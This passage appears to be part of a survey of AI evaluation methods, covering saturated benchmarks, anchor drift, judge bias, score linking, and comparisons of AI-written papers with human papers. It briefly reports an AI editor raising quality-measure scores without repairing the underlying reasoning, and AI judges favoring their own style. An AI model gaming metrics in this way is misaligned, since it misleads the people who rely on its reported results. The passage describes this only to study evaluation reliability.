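The same study gives an example of a judge misusing a longer reference. When five models had to compress groups of related documents into 100 words, overall scores fell from 9.1–9.4 to 4.2–6.8, and scores for avoiding invented content fell by about five points. Fahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge comparing each short summary with a much longer reference and treating omitted details as unsupported. The model that broke the 100-word limit most often received the highest score. These were observations, not controlled experiments, but the pattern is what one would expect if the judge penalized summaries for leaving out anything in the reference.

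To spread the scores out again, they replaced the general grades with a checklist built from the source document:

1. Before seeing any summary, GPT-4.1 lists the document's facts, the questions it answers, and the important people, organizations and things it describes.
2. It labels each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail.
3. It then checks each summary against the list, which stays the same for every model.

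The fact score, for instance, is

(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts)

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main facts and drops 24 of 30 supporting ones scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A summary that keeps everything scores 0 because it drops no supporting facts. A similar score applies to questions, and a third measures the share of descriptive details that the summary preserves.

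On the contracts, the gaps between the best and worst models grew to 0.32–0.48. GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, came first on all three scores. Fahimi and colleagues conclude that a company relying on the general grades would have paid for a larger model that did worse.

The paper's own table doesn't fully support this. Completeness, one of the four general grades, had not saturated, and its scores differed by 0.18 across the eight models. It also put GPT-4.1 mini first and ranked the other models in the same order as the new question score, except for two that tied on the question score. The checklist therefore widened differences that completeness had already shown. Much of the wider range comes from GPT-4o's poor results. Without that model, the range of question scores falls from 0.48 to 0.15.

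A wide spread of scores also doesn't make a ranking correct. Fahimi and colleagues did not test whether readers prefer the summaries that score well, and they name this as the next step. GPT-4.1 wrote the checklist and applied it, so it may have favored GPT-4.1 mini, whose style is similar, although another OpenAI model came last.

The checklist lets a system score higher than a person. The researchers tested it on 235 screenshots from bug reports that also had human summaries. Seven of the eight models preserved more descriptive details than the people did, and all eight scored higher on the main questions. The researchers treat the human summaries as a sensible target, not a maximum. The people who wrote them weren't trying to include every detail on the checklist, so their lower scores don't show that their summaries were worse to read.

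### What a win over the reference still proves

A win over a professional's deliverable is evidence that the output is good, as long as the deliverable was good. This remains true after the benchmark has saturated. A system that wins 95% of comparisons and one that wins 97% may be impossible to rank, but graders judged the output of both to be better than the professional's work nearly every time.

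A loss is weaker evidence that the output is bad. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs on GDPval most often judged them acceptable but not as good as the professional's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues reviewed only the losses this way, so the win rate can't rule out serious errors in outputs that won on other grounds, such as layout, where Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly strong.

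The win also applies only to the task as the benchmark set it. GDPval's prompts supply the context that a professional would normally have to find. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was needed. To test this weakness, the consultancy SemiAnalysis built GDPx, which places models in simulated workplaces where they have to search through files. The best model completed 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

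Models can also look worse against an absolute bar than they do by win rate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their organization's regular work, using the standards they apply to staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of those two newer models and four others, none of which met the standard for an employee.

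Whether a higher win rate is worth having depends on what happens to the output next. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the expert would need without the model, and w the win rate, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, H is 404 minutes and R is 109. For GPT-5, with w at 39% and M at about four and a half minutes, the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If w were 84.9% and M stayed the same, the speedup would be about 2.3 times. Even if the model always won, the speedup wouldn't exceed 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend almost two hours checking its work.

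## How can scores stay comparable when the reference, the judge or the tasks change?

A win rate is only meaningful for a particular anchor, judge and set of tasks. If any of these changes, a 60% win rate this year may not mean the same thing as 60% last year. This shift in meaning is called *anchor drift*. Evaluators sometimes cause it deliberately by *rebasing*, which means replacing the anchor and restating scores against the new one, but they can also cause it without noticing.

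### Where drift comes from

The easiest cause of score drift to prevent is a live baseline, where an evaluator sends every task to a commercial model at the time of the comparison. If the company improves the model without changing its name, every competitor's win rate falls. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid this by storing the baseline's answers once and reusing them, but this doesn't prevent the other causes of drift.

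Dubois and colleagues tried three judges and found that win rates also change with the judge. No single factor converts one judge's scores into another's. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral Large as the judge raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate from 19.3% to 28.9%. This shrinks its gap in strength behind the baseline by 37%, but the same change shrinks Claude 3 Opus's gap by 74%. An evaluator who changes the judge therefore has to judge the stored answers again, which is practical with a language model but not with experts who need an hour for each comparison.

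The judge matters less when tasks have correct answers. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three such tests and updated the tasks in a fourth. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points.

Evaluators can't always choose when to change judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two grader replacements made after the Gemini model used as the grader was withdrawn. In another test, the company uses an open language model to play the customer so that the same version stays available.

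When a revision only removes tasks, old and new scores can sometimes be converted. CritPt v2, a physics test, has 70 problems, but Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 in its index, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If a model scores h on the 40 and would solve all of the other 30, its score on the full test is (30 + 40h)/70, so 50% on the 40 corresponds to 71% on all 70. The conversion fails for weaker models, which would miss some of the 30. When a revision rewrites or adds tasks, no such formula exists, and the evaluator has to run the old models again.

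Human raters' standards can also drift. Chatbot Arena's voters grew harsher but still agreed about which model was better, so rising standards are a bigger problem for grades and absolute thresholds than for comparisons with a stored anchor.

Finally, later models may train on a published anchor. A model that has seen a professional's report may match it without being able to do such work for a new client. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* also warns that GPT-4 and Claude, as judges, may favor models fine-tuned on their outputs. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on several datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. Models trained on two datasets of GPT-4's answers had win rates of 87.3% and 86.2%, while one trained on a dataset built from web pages had a win rate of 88.2%. These results show no sign of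 a large advantage for models trained on GPT-4's answers, but the evidence is weak because the datasets differed in other ways too.

Keeping tasks private prevents this kind of leak. When Artificial Analysis revised its test of factual knowledge, it removed the 600 questions it had published.

### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard changed their baselines

AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On an early leaderboard, the win rates against it were 95.3% for GPT-4, 88.4% for Claude and 86.1% for ChatGPT. Version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline, and GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%, or 38.1% with the length correction.

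The judge changed at the same time, from GPT-4 on the original leaderboard to GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, according to the documentation for AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval* package. Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores how much of GPT-4's drop came from the stronger opponent and how much from the new judge. Judging the old comparisons with the new judge before changing the baseline would have separated the two effects.

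The new baseline made the scores of strong models more informative. The standard error of GPT-4's strength fell by about half, from 0.16 to 0.08. But scores were now crowded at the low end of the scale instead, with the five weakest models on the March 2024 leaderboard having corrected win rates between 2.1% and 4.0%.

AlpacaEval kept both leaderboards, and researchers went on using both baselines, so a win rate is close to useless unless the baseline is named. Nguyen and colleagues' best model won 91.7% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. GPT-4 scored 95.3% against that baseline and 38.1% against the other, so comparing the 91.7% with the 38.1% would wrongly suggest that Nguyen and colleagues' model was far ahead of GPT-4.

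According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official leaderboard has not changed since December 2024. In August 2025, the software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, which produces scores on another scale.

Arena-Hard began with GPT-4-0314 as its baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collects verdicts on 72 models against it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ten best models averaged between 0.67 and 0.79, so the baseline had become a weak opponent for them. Version 2.0, released in 2025, changed the prompts, the judges and the baseline together, so no calculation can turn an old score into a new one. The new version uses o3 Mini as the baseline for difficult requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, so a score of 50% refers to a different opponent in each part. Choosing o3 Mini worked well for ranking the models of that time, and it was among the best of the 22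 baselines that Don-Yehiya and colleagues later tried.

### The linking calculation

If only the anchor has changed, an evaluator can estimate old scores from new ones. Suppose the new anchor beats the old one on 70% of tasks, and a model beats the new anchor on 60%. The odds are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain:

2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, and 3.5 / (1 + 3.5) ≈ 78%

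The model should therefore beat the old anchor on about 78% of tasks. Applying the same calculation to AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the link, gives GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 98.5% against text-davinci-003. That figure is rough because different judges produced the two results it combines.

Dubois and colleagues' length correction can convert a whole leaderboard to another baseline. Their regression estimates separate terms for each model, so it can predict the win rate between any two models. For example, Claude 3 Opus has a corrected win rate of 40.4% against the current baseline, and GPT-4 has 38.1%. If we ignore differences in difficulty between instructions, these rates imply that Claude 3 Opus would beat GPT-4 about 52% of the time.

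All of this assumes transitivity, and every link adds error. With 805 tasks in each comparison, the standard errors of the two log odds in the first example are 0.077 and 0.072. If the errors are independent, the standard error of their sum is

√(0.077² + 0.072²) ≈ 0.105

The implied win rate has a 95% interval of 74% to 81%. A direct comparison would give 75% to 81%, so one link reduces precision only slightly. The standard error grows roughly with √k over k similar links.

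Departures from transitivity can add up faster, because they may all point in the same direction, and adding tasks would not reduce them. In the AlpacaEval experiment with 20 models, GPT-4 Turbo's predicted win rate against Claude 3 Opus differed from its actual win rate by four points, an error of 0.19 in log odds. Four such errors in the same direction would make one of two equal systems appear to beat the other 68% of the time.

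Linking can still be more accurate than a direct comparison when two systems are far apart. Suppose A beats B on 90% of tasks and B beats C on 90%. Multiplying the odds implies that A beats C on 98.8%. A judge that reverses one verdict in ten would measure the first two rates as 82% each, which gives 95.4% for A against C by the same method. If the judge compared A with C directly, it would measure only 89%. A well-chosen intermediate anchor can therefore avoid much of the error that the judge introduces when a system is compared directly with an outdated anchor.

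### Three scales in one year

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, with the 220 public tasks and language models as judges. The judges compare the files that two models submitted for the same task, and a statistical fit converts all the results into Elo ratings. These ratings measure only differences, so the company fixes one point on the scale by giving one competitor a set number. It has used three different fixed points since January 2026.

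This anchor has a smaller role than AlpacaEval's baseline. Competitors are mostly compared with others that have similar ratings, and few need to be compared with the anchor. A weak anchor therefore doesn't waste comparisons, and choosing a different one would shift every rating by the same amount without changing their order.

| Version | Fixed point | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| First, January 2026 | GPT-5.1 without reasoning = 1000 | Gemini 3 Pro, then Gemini 3.1 Pro |
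| v2, June 2026 | Human experts = 1000 | Panel of three models, updated in September |
| v2.1, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash = 1600 | Updated panel |

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked GPT-5.4 first, at 1667, and rated 74 entries above the anchor. The scale was fairly steady at that point. GPT-5.2 scored 1462, up from 1428 in *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* earlier in the year, a change within the margin of error.

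In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2 of GDPval-AA, which moved the fixed point to human performance, brought in the panel of judges and raised the number of steps a model may take from 100 to 250. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, gives ratings on both scales for two models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 1890 to 1638 and GPT-5.5 from 1769 to 1531. The drops of 252 and 238 points are nearly equal, as they should be if the main change was to the fixed point.

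Those two models can link the old scale to the new one. Their scores dropped by an average of 245, which puts human experts at about 1245 on the old scale, where GPT-5 had 1294. By the Elo formula, GPT-5 should then do better than the experts on about 57% of tasks, but in OpenAI's study, graded by human experts, it won or tied only 39%. The gap for GPT-5.5 is in the same direction. Its score of 1531 on the new scale corresponds to 95% against the experts, while OpenAI reported 84.9%. Part of the difference may come from the tools that Artificial Analysis gives the models. But AI judges also overrated AI work on the Remote Labor Index, so setting human experts at 1000 doesn't guarantee that human graders would agree with the scale.

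Ratings can change even when the anchor and the rules stay the same. Claude Fable 5's rating fell from 1818 when version 2 appeared to about 1756 a month later, as new models joined and Artificial Analysis refitted the ratings. To keep its overall index stable, the company froze each model's rating when it added the model, and converted it with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. Using the later rating would have lowered Claude Fable 5's contribution from 0.66 to 0.63. Freezing keeps published numbers from changing, but models added in different months may have ratings on slightly different scales.

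Version 2.1 pinned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and changed the fitting method to *Crowd-BT*, a form of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. It corrects for mistaken verdicts in the same way as Lee and colleagues' formula, but uses a single accuracy, η, instead of separate values for sensitivity and specificity. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgments. Suppose that η is 0.9 and one model wins 80% of its comparisons with another. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts them 241 Elo points apart. Crowd-BT treats some of the losses as judging errors, raises the true win rate to 87.5% and puts them 338 points apart. Version 2.1 therefore stretches the scale as well as shifting it, so subtracting a constant won't convert ratings from version 2 to version 2.1. The company reports that the order of the models largely stayed the same.

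The new scale also shows why an evaluator has to specify the exact build of an anchor model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page rates a later build, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, at 1746, plus or minus 21 points. That is 146 points above the anchor's 1600, so the later build should beat the anchor about 70% of the time. If the company had tested the later build under the old name and kept it at 1600, every other model's rating would have fallen by 146 points, even though the models' work hadn't changed. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, would have dropped from 1866 to 1720.

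The setting matters as much as the build. On the March leaderboard, GPT-5 had 1307 with high reasoning effort and 438 with minimal effort.

### How examination boards link one year to the next

Examination boards have a harder version of this problem, because each year's candidates answer new questions and can't go back to sit last year's paper. The boards do keep old *scripts*, the candidates' written answers, with their marks and grades. Examiners can judge these alongside new ones. Tom Bramley, who reviewed the British research on paired comparison, developed a way to turn such judgments into a grade boundary:

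1. Examiners receive packs of scripts from both years with the marks removed, and rank each pack by quality.
2. A relative of the Bradley–Terry model gives every script a strength.
3. For each year, the researchers fit a line relating a script's strength to its original mark.
4. They find the strength that corresponds to last year's boundary mark, and then the mark that corresponds to the same strength this year.

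This connects perceived quality to marks, which the earlier British comparisons did not do. Suppose strength rises by 0.1 per mark in both years, and scripts with the same mark are 0.4 stronger this year, perhaps because the questions were harder. A boundary of 60 last year then becomes 56. If the standard error of the 0.4 is 0.2, dividing by the slope of 0.1 gives a standard error of two marks for the boundary, and the 95% interval runs from about 52 to 60. Many candidates may have marks in that range.

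Examiners can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In a 1988 study of grading in British examinations, Good and Cresswell found that examiners didn't fully allow for a paper's difficulty, and tended to set grade boundaries too severely on harder papers and too generously on easier ones. Using more scripts would not remove this bias.

Language-model judges may well have the same weakness if they compare answers to old tasks with answers to new ones. Benchmark maintainers can usually avoid such comparisons by having an old model attempt the new tasks, if it is still available. The judge then compares answers to the same task, and the old model's results on both versions of the benchmark link their scores.

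### Estimating new models from solved tasks

A proposal from October 2026 uses reference models of known ability to get more information from a saturated benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutes, starts from the fact that two models can both solve a problem but differ in how they do it. Its method uses transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools:

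1. The reference models are those from the previous half-year, whose abilities are known from harder questions.
2. The saturated set consists of the questions that the three best reference models all answered correctly.
3. A judge compares a new model's transcripts with the reference models' transcripts. It sees only correct solutions, so the number of right answers reveals nothing.
4. The known abilities of the reference models convert these comparisons into an estimate for the new model.

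To test the estimates, the researchers measured the new models on the harder questions using *item response theory*, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Across 16 models and four fields (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), the estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that every new model was as good as the average reference model and 1.01 for having the judge score each transcript alone. Direct comparison was again much more informative than separate grades.

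The fivefold improvement probably overstates what the transcripts add, because the simple guess doesn't account for new models usually being better than those from the previous half-year. A guess that added a typical half-year's progress would have been a tougher test. The improvement was also statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

Much of the information came from the models' reasoning, which many companies don't release. Hiding the reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Even with reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the simple guess in coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

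The judge's estimates were badly wrong when a new type of model appeared. In early 2025, the reference models were ordinary chatbots, and five of the eight new models were the first to reason at length before answering. The judge underestimated the mathematical ability of those five by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other three. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only reduced the error from 6.20 to 3.37. These estimates are meant to inform decisions about safeguards, where underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. Testing a few new models on fresh, harder questions would show when the old references no longer apply, and would take much less work than replacing the whole benchmark.

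## How have AI-written papers been compared with vetted human papers?

Research papers are well suited to comparison with anchors because journals and conferences have already vetted many human papers. An evaluator can put an AI-written paper next to one that a demanding venue has accepted, hide who wrote each, and ask a judge which is better. If an AI system's papers won about half of these comparisons, they would be roughly as good, in that judge's view, as the papers the venue publishes.

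*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), a tournament run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich in which AI agents' empirical papers on economic policy compete against human-written ones. The human papers come from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, according to the catalog page *Project APE*. A small Gemini model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and isn't told which paper is AI-generated. The verdicts update each paper's rating in TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

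Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that the AI papers were winning 3.5% of their matches against human papers in February 2026, a gap of about 580 Elo points. A Gemini model judged the matches, and economists might not agree with its verdicts. Newer systems may also do better. Still, the result shows that papers from leading journals can serve as a fixed reference that AI papers rarely beat.

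Nobody seems to have run such a tournament, or published a detailed proposal for one, in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The closest experiment compared training methods instead of papers. Some alignment research makes claims that experiments can test, but some consists of arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and careful reading is almost the only way to check those arguments. Vetted papers would be especially useful as anchors for them, but hard to choose because experts disagree about which arguments are good.

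### Finding a fair opponent

A judge comparing two papers on different topics may prefer one because its topic is more interesting. A survey and a report of a new method are also hard to compare because they have different aims. The most careful attempt to deal with these problems is SciSlopBench, a benchmark introduced in *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, October 2026). It pairs each of 390 AI-written papers with a human one. Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs experiments and writes them up without human help. The other 247 were submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI.

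A human paper had to meet four conditions to serve as an anchor:

1. *Human authorship.* It first appeared in 2024 or earlier, or it is a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 in which Pangram, a commercial detector, attributes at most 5% of the text to AI.
2. *Acceptance.* A leading venue accepted it for its main program. Workshop papers, preprints and rejected submissions do not qualify.
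3. *Type.* It makes the same type of contribution as the AI paper: a method, framework, benchmark, dataset, analysis or survey.
4. *Usable source.* Its source file contains at least 2,500 words of main text in at least four sections.

The date rule is only a rough check on authorship, because some researchers were already writing with chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

Oh and colleagues looked for the qualifying paper closest in topic to the AI paper. They started with the papers it cites, since it presents its contribution as an advance on them. If none of these qualified, they searched 2,690 papers accepted at ICLR 2026. A language model used the titles and abstracts to rate how similar the topics were.

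Only 124 of the 166 papers FARS had produced cited a paper that met all four conditions. The main obstacle was matching the type of contribution, because AI papers often cite benchmarks and language models instead of studies like themselves. After the wider search, 22 FARS papers still had no suitable opponent, so the researchers left them out.

For Agents4Science, they relaxed the matching rules rather than drop any submissions. Of its 247 pairs, 62 don't meet the full standard, and in six of those the human paper is just the one with the most similar wording. Fifty-one of the 247 pairs are not about the same research problem. Strictly speaking, then, 328 of the benchmark's 390 pairs are "matched by research problem and contribution type".

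A close match can also create problems. In at least 186 pairs, the AI paper cites the human paper it is paired with, so a person who read both could work out which came first. The later paper might also look less original next to the work it builds on. Pairing papers that address the same problem independently would avoid this, but such pairs are rarer.

### A test that AI papers can't win

SciSlopBench tests whether a program can tell which paper in a pair is AI-written. Its designers expected AI papers to have weak connections between their parts, even when each paragraph reads well. They call these weaknesses "scientific slop" and measure six of them, scoring each as the share of items in the paper that have it. The table shows how often each measure gives the AI paper the worse score, counting ties as half.

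| Measure | What it counts as a fault | AI paper identified |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | A section, figure or table that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Content in the method diagram that doesn't show the method, such as experimental settings | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | A sentence that cites a work without relating it to any other | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | A table of results in a paper that never shows a concrete example | 76.4% |
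| Macro redundancy | A sentence that mostly repeats an earlier section word for word | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | A main claim that comes before its supporting context in the introduction | 58.6% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% |

Cross-section references alone did better than the combined score. The combined score generally weights the six measures equally, including the argument graph, which does only slightly better than chance.

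Other programs did much worse. Binoculars, which detects AI text by how predictable the wording is, identified the AI paper in 68.7% of pairs. Oh and colleagues also tried two automated reviewers, which grade papers as a conference reviewer would. CycleReviewer gave the AI paper the lower grade in 68.5% of pairs, and the reviewer built for the AI Scientist, another automated research system, did so in 61.5%.

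An AI paper is easier to identify when it can be compared with a human paper. If papers were judged one at a time, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers, the combined score would catch only 27% of the AI ones. Matching the topics of the two papers adds little. The AI paper has the worse score in 85.9% of matched pairs, and about 85.4% of the time when the two papers come from different pairs. Matching is still useful because it shows that the measures aren't just detecting differences in subject.

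The benchmark labels papers by who wrote them rather than by quality, so it marks a judge wrong for preferring the AI paper even when that paper is better. If the AI paper were better in 30 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge of quality would score 70%, while a program that merely recognized AI writing would score 100%.

The automated reviewers' results are easier to interpret as judgments of quality. Counting ties as half a win, the AI papers had win rates of 31.5% with CycleReviewer and 38.5% with the AI Scientist's reviewer. Both rates are far above the 3.5% in economics, but the papers, venues and judges were all different. Both reviewers also ran on fairly small models that are now old.

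A difference in file format may have made detection easier. The researchers read the human papers from their original source files but reconstructed 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. If the reconstruction missed some cross-references, those papers would look worse on the measure that best distinguished the two groups. The researchers compared 18 papers available in both formats and found a median of 20 section headings in the reconstructed versions and 21 in the originals. This suggests that the reconstruction kept most headings, but it doesn't test whether cross-references between sections were kept.

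### Do the measures say anything about quality?

To test whether reviewers also dislike these faults, Oh and colleagues scored 1,177 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and converted each paper's combined score into an estimated probability that AI had written it. The average estimate fell from 26% for papers that reviewers rated 2 to 12% for papers rated 9. In each of the nine years, rejected papers tended to look more AI-like than accepted ones. Most of these papers can't have been AI-written, since the early years predate ChatGPT, so the measures must reflect something that correlates with better reviews.

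This pattern is easier to see in this sample than it would be among ordinary submissions, because very good and very bad papers are overrepresented. The researchers chose papers across the whole range of ratings.

The ICLR 2026 papers had separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution. Papers with more slop had lower ratings on all three and lower overall ratings. This evidence is weaker, because the 691 papers were chosen to include some with a large share of AI-written text, and most of those were rejected. The slop measures may partly be detecting AI writing in papers that reviewers disliked for other reasons.

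Even a reliable correlation wouldn't let the measures replace a judge. Careful researchers may be more likely both to do sound work and to refer back to their tables, but adding those references doesn't make an experiment sound. In the team's revision tests, an AI editor could improve the scores without repairing the reasoning. An AI paper with less slop than the human paper it's compared with may therefore still be worse.

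### When the AI receives the research

A study at Google used the closest match possible by giving the AI system the results of the human paper it was competing with. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PaperOrchestra*, built a group of AI agents that turn research notes into a finished paper. They tested it on 200 papers accepted at CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and ICLR 2025. Since the human authors' notes weren't available, a language model recreated them from each published paper. PaperOrchestra received:

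- a summary of the idea, about 590 words long and without equations
- a log of the experiments with all the numerical results, about 1,500 words for the average CVPR paper and 2,400 for ICLR
- the figures from the original paper
- the conference's template and instructions

The system had to find related work, explain the contribution and write the text, but it didn't think of the idea, run the experiments or decide which results mattered. The comparison with the original therefore tests writing, and a good result wouldn't show that the system can do research.

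Eleven AI researchers compared manuscripts based on 40 of the papers. Each comparison paired PaperOrchestra's manuscript with the human original, a manuscript from the AI Scientist-v2, or one from a single language-model call. The researchers completed 180 comparisons across the 120 pairs. They rated PaperOrchestra's introduction and related work as equal to or better than the human paper's in 43% of those comparisons. They rated its overall quality above that of both AI alternatives but below that of the human papers.

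The 43% figure includes ties as full successes. If each tie counted as half a success, the rate would be between 21.5% and 43%, depending on the number of ties. The sample is also small. If a third of the 180 comparisons involved human papers, the 95% interval around the 43% would be about 30% to 56%.

When Song and colleagues gave the system a longer summary that included the equations, automated judges preferred the resulting paper in 43% to 56% of comparisons, up from 18% to 24% with the short summary. The extra detail made little difference to the literature review. An evaluator can therefore make an AI writer look better just by giving it more of the human authors' work.

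Two automated reviewers also decided whether they would accept each paper.

| Papers | AI Scientist-v2 reviewer | ScholarPeer |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR, human original | 71% | 86% |
| CVPR, PaperOrchestra | 48% | 84% |
| ICLR, human original | 63% | 94% |
| ICLR, PaperOrchestra | 22% | 81% |

ScholarPeer was a lenient reviewer. It accepted between 64% and 72% of the papers from the two weaker AI systems, so its 84% acceptance rate for PaperOrchestra does not show that PaperOrchestra had reached the standard of CVPR. The AI Scientist-v2 reviewer was too harsh, since it rejected about a third of the human papers, all of which the conferences had accepted. Both reviewers used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference comes from how they conduct the review. Without the vetted human papers, nobody could tell from the acceptance rates which reviewer was lenient and which was harsh.

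Automated judges were least reliable on the literature review. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave PaperOrchestra's CVPR reviews an average of 78.3 out of 100 and the human ones 71.1, although the human readers preferred the human version more often than not. Its judgments barely correlated with theirs (0.09). GPT-5 scored the AI and human reviews almost equally (54.0 and 53.7), and its judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the human readers'. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written PaperOrchestra's text, so self-preference may explain part of its higher scores. Song and colleagues found that the automated judges rewarded visible structure, such as a paragraph that moves explicitly from problem to gap to solution, while the human experts cared more about dense, useful facts and a natural argument.

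### Hiding who wrote the paper

Blinding is meant to stop a judge's opinion of AI from affecting the verdict, but removing the authors' names isn't enough to ensure this. In the PaperOrchestra study, some manuscripts still listed authors or had a conference header showing that they had been published, and readers were told to ignore these clues. A reader who noticed them would have known which paper was human. Experts may also have already read some of the originals, since they were published in their field.

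Style is harder to hide. The SciSlopBench results suggest that a reader could often pick out the AI paper just by checking whether sections refer to each other. A reader who distrusts AI might mark that paper down, while a language-model judge might prefer it because it resembles the model's own writing. Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting both papers in the same template and removing dates. They can also ask judges to guess which paper is AI-written and check whether those who guessed correctly were harsher on it. Editing the prose of both papers would hide more of the style, but it could also remove real differences in quality.

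In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Ten experts in AI for healthcare assessed 20 anonymous manuscripts on detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The system wrote some of them, and the rest were human papers from MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM, three conferences on medical imaging and bioinformatics. All the manuscripts addressed the same problem, so differences in topic could have little influence on the assessments.

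The experts graded each manuscript from 1 to 5 on five qualities instead of comparing them in pairs. The AI papers scored close to the human papers on novelty, reproducibility, coherence and clarity. They scored slightly lower on coverage (3.44 compared with 3.68), probably because they used fewer datasets and made fewer comparisons with other methods.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their system's papers approach the level of MICCAI papers and consistently surpass those from ISBI and BIBM. The clearest support is an automated reviewer's average scores, which were 4.60 for the AI papers, 4.86 for MICCAI, 4.06 for BIBM and 3.74 for ISBI. But 20 manuscripts are too few to establish this order. If there were five from each source, the AI papers would be only about 1.7 standard errors ahead of ISBI and 1.1 ahead of BIBM, so both leads could be due to chance, as could the smaller gap behind MICCAI.

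Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system's methods don't match the best existing ones, and that its code sometimes simplifies designs that are too complicated to implement. When that happens, the manuscript may describe a method that the experiments didn't fully test. An expert who sees only the manuscript is unlikely to notice, so similar grades for an AI paper and a human paper don't mean that the research behind them is equally sound. To compare the research itself, evaluators would have to give judges the code and results of both papers, and enough time to inspect them.

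### Letting a benchmark decide

In alignment research, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers at reducing faults such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in language models. The experiment avoided the problems of blinding and style by testing ideas instead of asking people to read about them. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

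For the human comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the study's ten faults. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The team then implemented each idea, trained a small language model with it three times and measured the results on the same benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

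On each benchmark, a method is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, as a percentage. The total is the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. A method also scores zero if it significantly damages the model's general abilities.

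The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On resistance to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, the AI method closed 67% of the gap and the human idea closed 10%. On flattery, the AI method closed 26% and the human idea closed 12%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

The agents and the human researchers worked under different conditions. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, saw the score of every attempt and could build on each other's methods. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. On jailbreaks, the agents needed 14.5 hours to pass the best human idea. On social bias, every human idea scored zero, but the agents also took 6.7 hours to score above zero. A human researcher who could have seen the scores and tried again might have done much better. Chen and colleagues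 therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

A fair contest could also give both sides equal budgets instead of equal hours, which may be more useful to a developer deciding where to spend money. The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, or around $960 for five of them over 48 hours. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200 at the rate the study paid. On these figures, a developer could probably afford many AI attempts for the price of one human idea, though the agents' figure leaves out the cost of the processors that trained all their methods.

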